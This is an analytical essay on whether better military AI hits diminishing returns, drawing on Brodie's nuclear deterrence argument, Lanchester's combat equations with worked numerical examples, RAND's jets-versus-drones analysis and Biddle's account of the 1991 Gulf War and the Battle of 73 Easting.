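# Does Better Military AI Reach a Point of Diminishing Returns?

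## What would it mean for better AI to stop deciding wars?

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work for armed forces that once needed human judgement, such as picking targets out of drone video, planning supply routes, flying aircraft, breaking into computer networks and advising commanders. Armies have used narrow systems for years. General-purpose models, which can do any of these jobs, are newer and still improving. Many people who write about them expect the military benefit to grow as the models improve, so that the country with the best AI wins its wars. Others expect the benefit of further improvement to shrink at some point, because a commander with a flawless plan still has to find the enemy, move troops over bad roads and replace the ammunition they fire.

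The disagreement is about how capability relates to military value. Capability is how well a system performs its tasks, and military value is how much that performance changes the result of fighting. For example, a planning system can double its score on a test without changing the position of the front line.

### Diminishing returns, ceilings and sufficiency

People who say that better AI will "stop mattering" in war may mean any of three things. Returns diminish when each further unit of capability adds less military value than the one before. They have a ceiling when more capability of the same kind cannot raise military value above a certain level. Capability reaches a sufficiency point when more of it, on either side, no longer changes who can achieve what. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

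Military value can keep rising without limit even when returns diminish. Suppose it grows with the logarithm of capability. Going from 10 units to 100 then adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000. Each extra unit adds less, but the total keeps rising, and it may rise quickly if the inputs grow fast enough. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, reports that developers trained today's largest models with more than ten billion times the computing used for the largest models of 2010. If every tenfold increase added one equal step of military value, that would be ten steps in about fifteen years, even though each extra chip would add far less at the end of that period than at the start.

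The limit on what better AI can add is easiest to see in air defence. A battery that already shoots down every missile in a raid cannot shoot down any more with better software. An article in Small Wars Journal predicts a similar limit at the top of the AI scale, with no practical difference between how an advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) and a superintelligence (AI better than people at everything) would fight a conflict. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the article's remark that no one can yet model the effects of superintelligence.

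A period in which better AI brings no further gains does not prove that a ceiling is near. Pruet and colleagues point out that many operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive but turn out badly only later. Their example is reorganising a supply network. If a trap's harm appears on the seventh move, a planner that improves from looking three moves ahead to six still misses it, but looking one move further reveals it. Pruet and colleagues treat smooth and abrupt gains as two limiting cases and leave open which pattern AI will follow.

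The sufficiency point is the most demanding of the three ideas because it concerns both sides. The battery that stops every missile this year has reached its ceiling, but its owner must keep improving it because it may fail against faster missiles next year. Past a sufficiency point, the owner could safely stop improving it.

### Brodie's absolute weapon

The best-known argument for a sufficiency point is about nuclear weapons. In 1946 Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, edited *The Absolute Weapon*, one of the first serious books on what the atomic bomb would do to war. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) explained that before the atomic bomb, attack and defence in the air had more or less kept up with each other. Bombers flew faster and higher, and defenders answered with radar and shells that burst close to their targets. Bombing took effect through long campaigns,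 so a defence that destroyed even one bomber in ten on each raid could wear the attacker out.

The atomic bomb changed that calculation. On 28 August 1944, British defences shot down 97 of the 101 V-1 flying bombs that approached England, their best day against the weapon. London withstood the four that reached it, but it could not have withstood four atomic bombs. The advantage of having more bombs also shrinks quickly. If 2,000 are enough to destroy either country's economy, a state with 6,000 has hardly any advantage over one with 2,000. Brodie concluded that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, must from now on be to avert them.

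The bomb is "absolute" in this sense because it never has to fight another bomb, so its value does not depend on outclassing the enemy's. Tanks and fighter aircraft are different. Much of their job is to beat other tanks and fighters, so a better enemy model can make them nearly worthless without damaging them. Something like this happened to the world's battleships in 1906, when Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose guns made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own.

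Brodie attached conditions. The victim of an attack must be able to strike back (later called secure retaliation), and a state with a monopoly of bombs, or a very large lead in the means of delivering them, might still escape punishment. But Brodie thought a lead in aircraft and rockets mattered only up to "a certain common level, beyond which additional development may matter little". That level is a sufficiency point, though Brodie did not use the term. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz later made the same point, in a line quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*: "A minimal deterrent deters as well as a maximal one."

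A Hoover Institution essay on Brodie's book objects that it based a permanent doctrine on the destruction of two flimsy, unprepared cities, and that a 20-kiloton bomb may do little damage to a hardened target. This is a fair objection to calling the bomb "absolute", but it weakens the argument about deterrence less, because a government with good bunkers can still lose its cities.

### Is military AI more like a bomb or a fighter?

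Officials and experts often compare advanced AI with the atomic bomb, and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* asks how far the comparison holds. By Brodie's test, it fits most current uses of military AI poorly. Software that flies a drone against other drones, disguises a column of trucks from enemy image recognition or looks for vulnerabilities in an enemy network works against something the other side is also improving. Its advantage, like a fighter plane's, depends on being ahead of the opponent, whatever the absolute level.

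A few military tasks depend less on what the enemy does. Scheduling spare parts through a port that isn't under attack is about equally hard whatever software the enemy has, and once the schedule is close to perfect, better AI can improve it only slightly. A ceiling is most plausible for tasks like these, though reaching it would not make AI an absolute weapon either.

The comparison with the bomb is stronger if we consider what AI might invent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) describes superintelligence as more than a new weapon because it would speed up all later military innovation. Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose advances have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons did. For example, the marine chronometer, a clock for finding longitude at sea, came out of commercial navigation, and countries that had been safe from European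 navies soon became vulnerable to them. A ceiling on AI's value as a pilot or planner would not by itself limit its value as an inventor, so any claim that there is a ceiling has to specify the job.

### Fog and friction

Much of the case for expecting diminishing returns goes back to two ideas in *On War*, a nineteenth-century book by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. He wrote that "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult", and tried to explain the difficulty to readers who had never seen a battle.

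Fog is uncertainty about the enemy, one's own forces and the surroundings. Clausewitz illustrates it with literal fog, which prevents an army from discovering the enemy in time, a battery from firing at the right moment, and a report from reaching the general. Later writers extended the term to cover any missing, late or false information.

Friction is the accidents, delays and errors that make simple actions hard. Rain can turn a battalion's three-hour march into one of perhaps eight hours, so that it arrives too late even though nobody gave a foolish order. Clausewitz compared this to a traveller who expects an easy last stretch before nightfall, but finds no post-horses at the station and then meets hills, bad roads and darkness. Much more can go wrong in an army than on a traveller's journey, because an army is made up of many individuals, and even the least important of them can delay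 the rest.

Clausewitz counted fog as a source of friction, but separating the two is useful here because they would limit AI in different ways. A more capable system can reduce fog to the extent that the missing fact has left a trace in the data. With friction, it can predict that a march on a wet road will take eight hours and send the battalion off earlier, which helps a good deal, but the road will still slow the march.

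Enemies also add to the fog of war on purpose. In *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, Hughes (2020) warned that AI might thicken it, partly because AI systems can themselves be deceived. Researchers had used a few strips of tape to make a driverless car read a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, and Hughes, a US Air Force pilot, expected armies to hide targets in the same way. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but deception can improve too, so the outcome again depends on relative advantage.

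### Value against whom, and for what?

Whether returns flatten also depends on how they are measured. Most tests and many simulations measure results against an opponent whose weapons and methods stay the same while one's own AI improves, because this is the easiest to arrange. Results can also be measured against an opponent who improves too, which is closer to a long war or an arms race. A third measure is whether the government that fought the war achieved its political aims.

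An invented war shows how far these can diverge. Let a number stand for the capability of each side's AI, and suppose that Blue's chance of winning a battle is Blue's number divided by the sum of the two:

P(Blue wins) = B / (B + R)

Blue's government wants to install a friendly regime in Red's capital. To do that, it must win in battle, and even when it wins, the population accepts the new regime only three times in ten.

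| Blue's capability | Blue wins the battle, Red stays at 10 | Blue wins the battle, Red keeps pace | Blue gets its regime, Red stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| 20 | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| 40 | 80% | 50% | 24% |
| 80 | 89% | 50% | 27% |
| 160 | 94% | 50% | 28% |

If Red does not improve, Blue's first doubling adds 17 percentage points and its fourth adds five. Returns diminish as the total approaches 100%.

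If Red keeps pace, a sixteenfold improvement in Blue's AI doesn't raise Blue's chance of winning. But AI still decides this war, because if Blue stops at 160 while Red goes on to 320, Blue's chance drops from 50% to 33%. Starting from parity, a doubling that the other side fails to match raises a side's chance of winning by 17 percentage points, whether it goes from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. This war therefore has no sufficiency point, even though Blue's returns against a fixed enemy look almost exhausted.

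The last column levels off at 30% for a reason unrelated to Blue's AI. The political result can also improve while the military one stays the same. An army that already wins every battle can't win more with better software, but if the software halves its casualties, voters at home may tolerate the war for longer, which may improve the political result.

The formula is a simplification that real combat does not follow, but it shows why we can infer little about the other measures when one stays flat.

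### The two main positions

One position is that returns to military AI flatten well before one side can dominate. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) accepts that AGI would bring real military advantages but argues that they are easy to overstate. Weisiger expects opponents to learn to be unpredictable, so that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time. Weisiger also argues that even the best route through a well-prepared defence brings serious losses, and that each innovation provokes countermeasures. In this view, the need to replace heavy losses limits what AI can do, and victory on the battlefield does not deliver political control, as the United States found in Iraq and Afghanistan. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a wider family of views called the replacement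 doctrine, which holds that AI will take over much of the work people do now but will not produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others.

The opposing position, which Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, is that returns continue until the leader can defeat everyone else. In this view, AI that automates AI research turns a small lead into a large one, and the leader then uses it to develop weapons that neutralise other states' defences at little cost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the result a decisive strategic advantage, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), expects those who have superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't". In *Superintelligence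 Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues liken a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it would also overturn the nuclear balance.

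## How far can quality make up for numbers?

A country with the best AI may still have fewer tanks, ships and aircraft than its enemy. Clausewitz thought that in the Europe of his day even the most talented general would struggle to beat an army twice as large, but those armies fought with much the same weapons. During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, wrote equations to work out how much better the smaller side's weapons would have to be. A century later, the US Army still based many of its combat simulations on versions of them.

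### The square law and the linear law

Suppose that Blue has B units, which might be tanks or drones, and Red has R. Each Blue unit destroys b Red units per hour while it survives, and each Red unit destroys r Blue units. If all the units can see the enemy, aim, and switch to a new target after each kill, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves bB dB = rR dR. Integrating both sides gives

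bB² − rR² = constant

If this quantity starts positive, it stays positive, so Red must run out of units first. A side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. This is Lanchester's square law, which MacKay derives in the same way in *Lanchester combat models* (2005).

Numbers are squared because they help in two ways. Doubling the number of units doubles the fire on the enemy and also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets. Doubling each unit's rate of killing has only the first effect.

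In other kinds of fighting, strength grows in proportion to numbers rather than to their square. A swordsman can usually fight only the opponent in front of him, while the others wait their turn. If n duels are going on, Blue loses rn soldiers per hour and Red loses bn. Dividing one rate by the other cancels the n, so bB − rR stays constant, and each side's strength is its quality times its number. This is called the linear law. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019), a study of the 1943 tank battle of Kursk, also describes it as a series of one-on-one duels.

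Artillery firing blind into an area follows the linear law for a different reason. Its shells land at random, so they hit more when more units are standing there:

dB/dt = −rRB

dR/dt = −bBR

The product of B and R cancels, so bB − rR again stays constant. Doubling the number of guns doubles the fire but also gives the enemy's shells twice as much to hit. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) likewise applies the linear law to hand-to-hand fighting and indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

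A side outnumbered two to one therefore needs twice the quality to fight to a draw under the linear law and four times the quality under the square law. Which law applies can change during a battle. In MacKay's example, tanks spread out along the edge of a wood so that the enemy has to fire without aiming. If the enemy finds a way to aim, the tanks must regroup quickly or be defeated a few at a time. Software that finds targets can therefore change which law applies, as well as raise the hit rate.

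### A hundred units against two hundred

Suppose Blue has 100 units, Red has 200, and the square law applies. If q is Blue's relative quality, b divided by r, then Blue's strength is 100² × q and Red's is 200², so Blue needs a q of 4 to draw. With a higher q, Blue destroys every Red unit and has 100 × √(1 − 4/q) of its own left.

| Blue's relative quality | Blue survivors | Blue losses | Red losses per Blue loss |
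|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 9 | 75 | 25 | 8 |
| 16 | 87 | 13 | 15 |
| 36 | 94 | 6 | 35 |
| 100 | 98 | 2 | 99 |

Near the threshold, a small improvement in quality can decide who wins. At three times Red's quality, Blue loses its whole force and 100 Red units survive. At five times, Blue wins with 45 units left. Raising Blue's quality from 36 to 100 times Red's saves only four more Blue units.

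Returns clearly diminish if we count Blue's survivors, but not if we count its kills per loss. The last column shows that once Blue is well past the threshold, its kills per loss rise almost exactly in proportion to its quality. Survivors may matter most to a government that expects to fight one battle. For a government that expects to fight thirty, or whose voters care about the number of deaths, the difference between six losses and two is large.

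The flat part of the table also depends on Red having 200 units. If Red fields 400, Blue needs 16 times Red's quality just to draw, and it loses every unit in doing so. Against 200 units, the same quality left Blue with 87 survivors. At 36 times Red's quality, Blue beats the 400 with 75 survivors, the same result that a quality of 9 gave against 200. Every time Red doubles its numbers, Blue has to quadruple its quality to get the same result. An improvement that adds almost nothing against 200 units can therefore decide the battle against 400, so Blue cannot treat its quality as sufficient unless it knows how many units Red can build.

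### Hit rates and interception rates

Much of the improvement AI makes to a weapon is in accuracy, and no weapon can hit more than 100% of the time. If a gun already hits with 90% of its shots, better aim can increase its hits by at most a ninth. A gun that hits with 25% could score up to four times as many hits, which under the square law is worth as much as doubling the number of guns. The most accurate armies therefore have the least to gain from better aim, and have to improve quality further in other ways, such as range, rate of fire or protection.

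The same improvement in accuracy can matter more in defence than in attack. If a weapon's hit rate rises from 90% to 99%, 100 shots produce 99 hits instead of 90, a gain of one tenth. If an air defence's interception rate rises from 90% to 99%, only one missile in 100 gets through instead of ten. A shooter who misses usually has to fire again, but when a missile gets through, the defender loses whatever it strikes.

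In Lanchester's equations, relative quality is b divided by r, so Blue can raise it by killing faster or by becoming harder to kill. When the Blue force with a quality of 9 faces 200 Red units, raising its hit rate from 90% to 99% lifts its quality to 9.9 and its survivors from 75 to 77. If its units instead stop 99% of incoming shots rather than 90%, Red's killing rate falls to a tenth of what it was, Blue's quality rises to 90, and 98 units survive.

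Whether returns to interception diminish depends again on what we count. In the war that began on 28 February 2026, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in 39 days, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). Suppose, purely for illustration, that defenders had stopped 90% of those 6,600 weapons, so that about 660 got through. At 99%, 66 would have got through, and at 99.9%, about seven. Going from 90% to 99% prevents almost 600 strikes, while going from 99% to 99.9% prevents only about 60 more, so returns diminish if we count strikes prevented. But with each improvement, Iran would also have to launch ten times as many weapons to do the same damage, and returns measured that way do not diminish.

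For a single target that one hit would destroy, such as an important radar, returns from better interception first rise and then fall. If 20 missiles are fired at the radar and each interception is independent, the radar has a 12% chance of surviving at a 90% interception rate, 82% at 99% and 98% at 99.9%.

A fixed interception rate is a simplification, because a large enough raid can overwhelm a defence. The Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* pairs Lanchester's laws with equations Wayne Hughes, an American naval analyst, developed for missile battles between warships. Hughes subtracts the missiles the defenders can stop from the accurate missiles in the salvo, then divides the remainder by the number of hits needed to disable a ship. Suppose ten ships fire four accurate missiles each, and ten defending ships can stop three each. Ten missiles get through, and if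 two hits disable a ship, the defenders lose five. If each defender can stop four, they lose none. Stopping six each would save no more ships from this salvo, but the attacker would need more than 15 ships, instead of more than ten, to get a missile through.

### RAND's jets and drones

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, applied Lanchester's arithmetic to AI in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a report published on 22 January 2026. They divide war into contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence. They call their assessment preliminary, and advise the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass and deception, leave local units to decide how to carry out orders, and make networks more resilient.

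The main example of quality against quantity in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* is an air battle between 300 elite autonomous jets and 950 cheaper drones. Each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. A side's strength is the lethality of each aircraft times the square of the number of aircraft, which gives the jets 810,000 (9 × 300²) and the drones 902,500 (950²). The drones win, and about 300 of them survive.

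Although each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, the jets shoot down only about 650 drones in the square-law battle, or a little over two per jet, because so many drones are firing at them. ScienceBlog incorrectly describes the jets' advantage as nine kills per loss. At that ratio, they could shoot down 2,700 drones before the last jet fell, and would win easily.

Heitzenrater and colleagues estimate that in 1945 Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had about nine times the lethality of the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. Three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to cancel that advantage. The researchers suggest that a ninefold advantage in lethality is probably about the best any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent of similar standing. One pair of aircraft is thin evidence for such a limit. People also designed and flew both aircraft,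 so the comparison cannot rule out a larger gap if AI becomes much better than people at either job.

The argument from cost is stronger. An uncrewed aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The RAND team estimates that a robotic fighter roughly similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone, would cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20 fighter. If the elite jets cost as much as J-20s, the 950 drones would cost about a third less than the 300 jets, whereas in the past the side that relied on numbers had to spend more than its opponent.

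Under the square law, a jet that costs as much as c drones is worth its price only if it is more than c² times as effective as one drone. At a cost ratio of 4.7, the threshold is about 22, well above RAND's suggested limit of nine. But if extra equipment raises the price of the drones until a jet costs only three times as much as one, the threshold falls to nine and the drones no longer have an advantage.

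*Updating Augustine's Law*, a study of rising fighter prices from the Washington research institute CSIS, presents autonomous aircraft as a potentially cheaper alternative to crewed fighters, but cites an earlier American programme for low-cost uncrewed aircraft as a warning. The study's prices leave out development and maintenance, though, and maintenance can be expensive. A 2023 US government audit put the lifetime cost of sustaining the F-35 fighter fleet at $1.58 trillion, so autonomous aircraft that mostly sit in storage might save more than their purchase price suggests.

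The most doubtful step is the choice of law. If the linear law applies, the jets' strength is 9 × 300, or 2,700, against 950 for the drones, and the jets win comfortably. MacKay argues that a small force of very high quality may fight by the linear law at first, even when both sides aim, because its units find targets easily while most of the enemy's units cannot bring their weapons to bear. In MacKay's equations for this case, each jet would in effect face one drone at a time. By the time 150 jets had been lost, only about 230 drones would remain, and the remaining jets would win even if the square law applied from then on.

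The RAND result holds only if many drones can attack the same jet at once. Long-range missiles and shared targeting data make this easier, and AI can help coordinate a large swarm. Better AI may therefore help the larger force even if it does little to improve any one aircraft.

### Can every cheap drone have good AI?

Governments have usually had to choose between good weapons and many weapons because both come out of the same budget. Software eases that tradeoff because once a company has trained a targeting model, another copy costs almost nothing. A country could put its best software into its cheapest drones and have both quality and numbers.

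DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, reports that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells AI targeting modules for $70, and that Ukrainian factories make up to 200,000 first-person-view drones a month (small drones steered through an onboard camera). Fitting a module to every drone would cost $14 million a month, less than a fifth of the price of one F-35. Horowitz and Kahn call such large numbers of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons "precise mass" in *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*.

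The objection is right about AI that fits on a drone. Under the square law, a force's strength is the quality of its units times the square of their number, so software that makes every unit four times as effective is worth as much as doubling the force, whether the force has 100 units or 100,000. The objection is also consistent with the RAND argument, which depends on AI making cheap aircraft good enough to fight. But it undermines the idea that a country must choose between a few intelligent weapons and many simple ones.

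There is a limit to how much AI can raise quality. A $70 module cannot give a small drone more range or a heavier warhead, so the rest of the aircraft soon limits what the software can add. If the enemy copies the software or obtains something equally good, the improvements cancel out and the side with more units wins. A lead in software that spreads easily may therefore make numbers more important than before.

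Getting software into use across one's own forces takes longer than copying a file. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones as a case study of eight bottlenecks that slow the adoption of AI. At RAND, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, write that the US defence department will have to become more agile and innovative throughout its culture. But a partial rollout still helps. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force is the average quality of its units times the square of their total number. If half of 100 drones become four times as effective, the average quality rises from 1 to 2.5 and the force can match 158 of the old drones, compared with 200 if all of them improve.

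### How well the laws fit real battles

Lanchester's laws describe a battle in which every unit on a side is identical, nobody arrives or retreats, and the fighting goes on until one side has no units left. Real armies usually withdraw long before that. The equations also leave out terrain, morale, supplies, surprise and luck.

Unsurprisingly, the laws fit the historical record badly. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) tests the square law on daily records from Kursk and from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces captured in 1945. At Kursk, the law's predictions were worse than guessing the average every day. At Iwo Jima, it did much better, and in one of three scenarios it explained about as much of the variation as the paper's own more complex model.

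MacKay expects the square law to fit battle records poorly. Few people keep accurate daily counts during the kind of continuous slaughter it describes, and the battles with good records tend to be collections of small, separate fights. So a bad fit to a whole campaign doesn't show that the law fails in a single air or tank battle.

In a more general version of these laws, strength is quality times numbers raised to a power, where a power of 2 gives the square law and 1 gives the linear law. Analysts have also tried to estimate this power from data. MacKay reports an analysis of many battles by the researcher Dean Hartley that implies a power of about 0.7. At that value, a side facing twice its numbers needs only 1.6 times the quality to draw. The 950 drones in the RAND example beat the 300 jets only if the power is above about 1.9. If the drones' owner spent as much as the jets' owner and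 bought 1,410 drones, they would win at any power above about 1.4.

Hartley's figure is no more reliable as a law than Lanchester's. The best-fitting exponents vary so much from battle to battle that MacKay considers such models of little use for predicting any particular one. The equations are better at showing which conditions make numbers count for more. They only weakly support any exact exchange rate between quality and quantity, including four to one.

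They also show that the outcome depends heavily on how a commander uses a force. Suppose each of Blue's 100 units has only three times the quality of a Red unit. Blue loses if it fights 200 Red units together. If it can split them into two groups of 100 and fight one group at a time, it wins, with 82 units left after the first fight and 58 after the second. Splitting Red in half has the same effect as doubling the quality of every Blue unit.

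## Why was the 1991 Gulf War so one-sided?

Lanchester's equations treat quality as a single number, whatever its source. A tank may destroy more enemies because it has a better gun, because its crew shoots better, or because the enemy parked in the open. The 1991 Gulf War is the best-known case in the debate over which of these matters most. After Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, a coalition of 39 countries led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out with about five weeks of bombing and a 100-hour ground war.

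The coalition had 795,000 troops at its peak, according to Mueller's *The Perfect Enemy* (1995). A paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) puts the number killed at about 240, which is roughly one in every 3,300 troops.

Almost nobody expected the war to be so one-sided. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* collects the predictions. In December 1990 the military's medical planners reportedly expected 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed. In mid-February 1991 the US Army's personnel command still forecast 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat. The political scientist Barry Posen expected 4,000 to 10,000 casualties, using loss rates from Normandy and from Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973. Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, used a combat model and predicted between 1,049 and 4,136 American deaths. The closest forecast came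 from John Mearsheimer, another political scientist, who expected a week of fighting and fewer than 1,000 Americans killed. He based it on his judgment of how much better one army was than the other, without using a model.

The low death toll strongly influenced military thought. The Pentagon's final report on the war, discussed in War on the Rocks, credited a "military-technological revolution", and many analysts concluded that sensors and precise weapons would decide future wars. Stephen Biddle, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, disputed this in a 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*. He answered four critics in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997).

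Biddle was trying to explain the Coalition's surprisingly low loss rate. The Coalition's victory surprised few people, but its loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967, and optimists had used Israel's victory that year as their model for the coming war. An explanation that fits both wars equally well therefore doesn't explain why the Coalition's loss rate was so much lower.

### Explanations that fall short on their own

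Air power, the most obvious explanation, seems insufficient on its own. Bombing destroyed much Iraqi equipment, including about a quarter of the armour of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best-equipped force, but some 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived. At least 1,200 of these stood in the path of VII Corps, the main American armoured force, and many of their crews fought back. Israel's entire army had fewer armoured vehicles in 1967, about 1,000. If the surviving Iraqis had inflicted as many casualties per head as the Arab armies did that year, the Coalition's loss rate would have been more than ten times higher.

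Better tanks don't explain the result either. The US Army's M1A1 had advanced armour, a powerful gun and thermal sights, which show warm objects through darkness and dust. But the Marines fought through hundreds of Iraqi vehicles in M60A1 tanks, a 1960s design, and suffered no heavier losses than the Army. Thousands of thinly armoured troop carriers and scout vehicles also went into close combat, and few were lost. In mock battles at the National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s regularly lose to a resident opposing force that has Iraqi-type equipment and is very highly skilled. Knowing the ground well inflates that force's record, but if the tank alone could guarantee victory, the M1A1 units should still win.

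Mueller thinks the war was so one-sided because the Iraqi army had little intention of fighting. Many soldiers had gone home on leave before the war and never returned, their leaders had hardly any strategy, and he believes most of the remaining will to fight had gone "before a shot was fired". In his view, the war mainly showed how easy it is to overrun such an enemy, and most Iraqi troops fled or surrendered, so only a few thousand died.

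This fits the conscripts at the frontier well but the Republican Guard badly. Guard units fired back, counterattacked and removed their casualties from the field, and some that could hear a neighbouring unit being destroyed still refused to surrender. Biddle accepts that the two parts of the Iraqi army behaved very differently. The disagreement is about whether the part that fought was big enough to have caused heavy losses. It had 1,200 armoured vehicles, which was probably enough.

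Numbers helped the Coalition more than its commanders admitted. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led it, insisted that Iraq had outnumbered his forces, and official estimates put 545,000 Iraqi troops in and around Kuwait. Mueller cites an Air Force survey that found no more than 336,000 at the start of the war, and a congressional report that found about 183,000 by the start of the ground offensive. But having more troops overall does not explain how the Americans won some battles with tiny losses while outnumbered about three to one. Under the square law, a force in that position needs nine times the enemy's quality just to draw.

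The last possible explanation is strategy. Early American plans called for a frontal attack by a single Army corps, but worry about casualties led Washington to approve a wide sweep around the Iraqi flank with two corps. The sweep avoided the strongest defences at the border. Once it began, though, the Iraqis moved a blocking force of about five divisions directly across VII Corps' route, so the Americans still had to attack prepared positions head-on, which usually means heavy casualties for the attacker.

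### How weapons punished mistakes

Biddle argues that advanced weapons and unequal skill multiplied each other's effects. The difference in skill was largely in force employment, or how an army uses its troops and weapons: cover, concealment, coordination, timing and manoeuvre. A well-trained crew digs its tank in below ground level so that an attacker can't see it until close range, then fires at the thinner side armour of the attacker's tank. Scouts ahead warn the crew, and artillery and infantry support it. Attackers facing such troops find few targets for their long-range guns and thermal sights.

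The Iraqis did little of this. Their engineers did not know how to prepare a proper fighting position for a vehicle. Their commanders had not arranged for scouts to check in by radio at fixed times, though even a one-word message would have prevented surprise. They launched counterattacks without asking for artillery support and abandoned broken-down vehicles that American soldiers drove away after minor repairs. An army with 1960s weapons could have exploited some of these mistakes, but one with 1991 weapons could exploit nearly all of them, from a distance and at once.

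Better weapons therefore widen the gap between armies that can hide, spread out and coordinate and armies that cannot, but they change the balance between two skilled armies much less. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book in which Biddle extended the argument to modern war in general, similarly summarises 1991 as a case in which the allies' technological edge served mainly to punish Iraqi errors.

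An older example comes from the First World War. In November 1917, at Cambrai in northern France, British tanks attacked in large numbers for the first time, and the German regiments in one sector lost about 85% of their men on the first day. In training over the next 39 weeks, German artillery crews learned to aim directly at tanks, and infantry learned to attack tanks with grenades as the tanks climbed out of trenches. At Amiens in August 1918, the attackers' advantage in firepower was almost three times what it had been at Cambrai, yet the German loss rate fell to about 66%. The share of attacking tanks that the Germans knocked out on the first day rose from 15% to more than 45%, although German equipment had hardly changed.

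### Refighting the Battle of 73 Easting

Simulations can test how a battle might have gone if the Iraqis had been better trained. The Battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map, took place on 26 February 1991. Part of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, which was scouting ahead of VII Corps, ran into a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. According to *Recreating the Battle of 73 Easting in a Constructive Combat Model* (Daniels and Petty, 2012), one American troop came over a rise, met eight T-72 tanks with supporting vehicles, and destroyed them within four minutes without loss. In the whole battle, Iraqi fire destroyed only one Bradley, a lightly armoured scout vehicle, and an American missile hit another by mistake.

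Researchers walked the battlefield soon afterwards, interviewed the participants and studied radio recordings, which made this one of the best-documented battles in history. In *73 Easting Battle Replication* (1992), Christenson and Zirkle fed the data into Janus, an Army simulation that can represent each tank and gun separately. They first adjusted the model until it reproduced what had happened, then changed one thing at a time, such as the weather or the direction the Iraqi vehicles faced.

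Biddle used the combat simulation Janus to test whether skill and technology multiply each other's effects. His experiments focused on two Iraqi errors: badly prepared positions and the lack of warning. Troops in Janus perform as well as Americans unless the user adds mistakes, so removing both errors produced an Iraqi brigade with American skill and Iraqi equipment.

| What changed in the simulation | US vehicle losses compared with the real battle |
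|---|---|
| US forces lose advanced technology, Iraqis still make their errors | about 10 times higher |
| US forces keep their technology, Iraqis fight with American skill | more than 20 times higher |
| US forces attack in a strung-out formation typical of poorly trained units, equipment unchanged | about 10 times higher |

Each row removes one part of the American advantage, and each time the extraordinary result disappears. The second row matters most for military AI because it changes only the enemy. The American weapons are as good as they were in 1991, yet the regiment might have lost about 70% of its vehicles. Biddle adds that partial improvement would have helped the Iraqis little, because a defender who fixes one serious mistake out of dozens still leaves plenty of others for an enemy with modern weapons to exploit.

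The table's rows don't change skill and technology by comparable amounts, so they don't show that skill is worth twice as much as technology. Raising the Iraqi army of 1991 to American standards of skill would be an enormous change, and no army could make it in a few months.

The precise multiples are also not very reliable. Daniels and Petty tried to recreate the battle in a different, commercial simulation and found that, as in other models, the Americans lost far more vehicles than they did in the real battle. Even after corrections for the sandstorm, the sights and the speed of the guns, the simulated Iraqis were too deadly. To get closer to the historical result, they cut the hit rate of the Iraqi tank guns to 10% of its original value and that of the other main Iraqi vehicle gun to 25%.

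The cuts could represent bad Iraqi gunnery, which is how Daniels and Petty justify them, and that would support Biddle. But they could also be compensating for things the model gets wrong, such as terrain, ammunition or the shock of a sudden attack. If a model needs a tenfold correction to reproduce a real battle, a tenfold change in a hypothetical one is a rough indication at best. The direction of Biddle's results is more secure than their size, because the mock battles in the Mojave and the German recovery after Cambrai support the same direction without relying on Janus.

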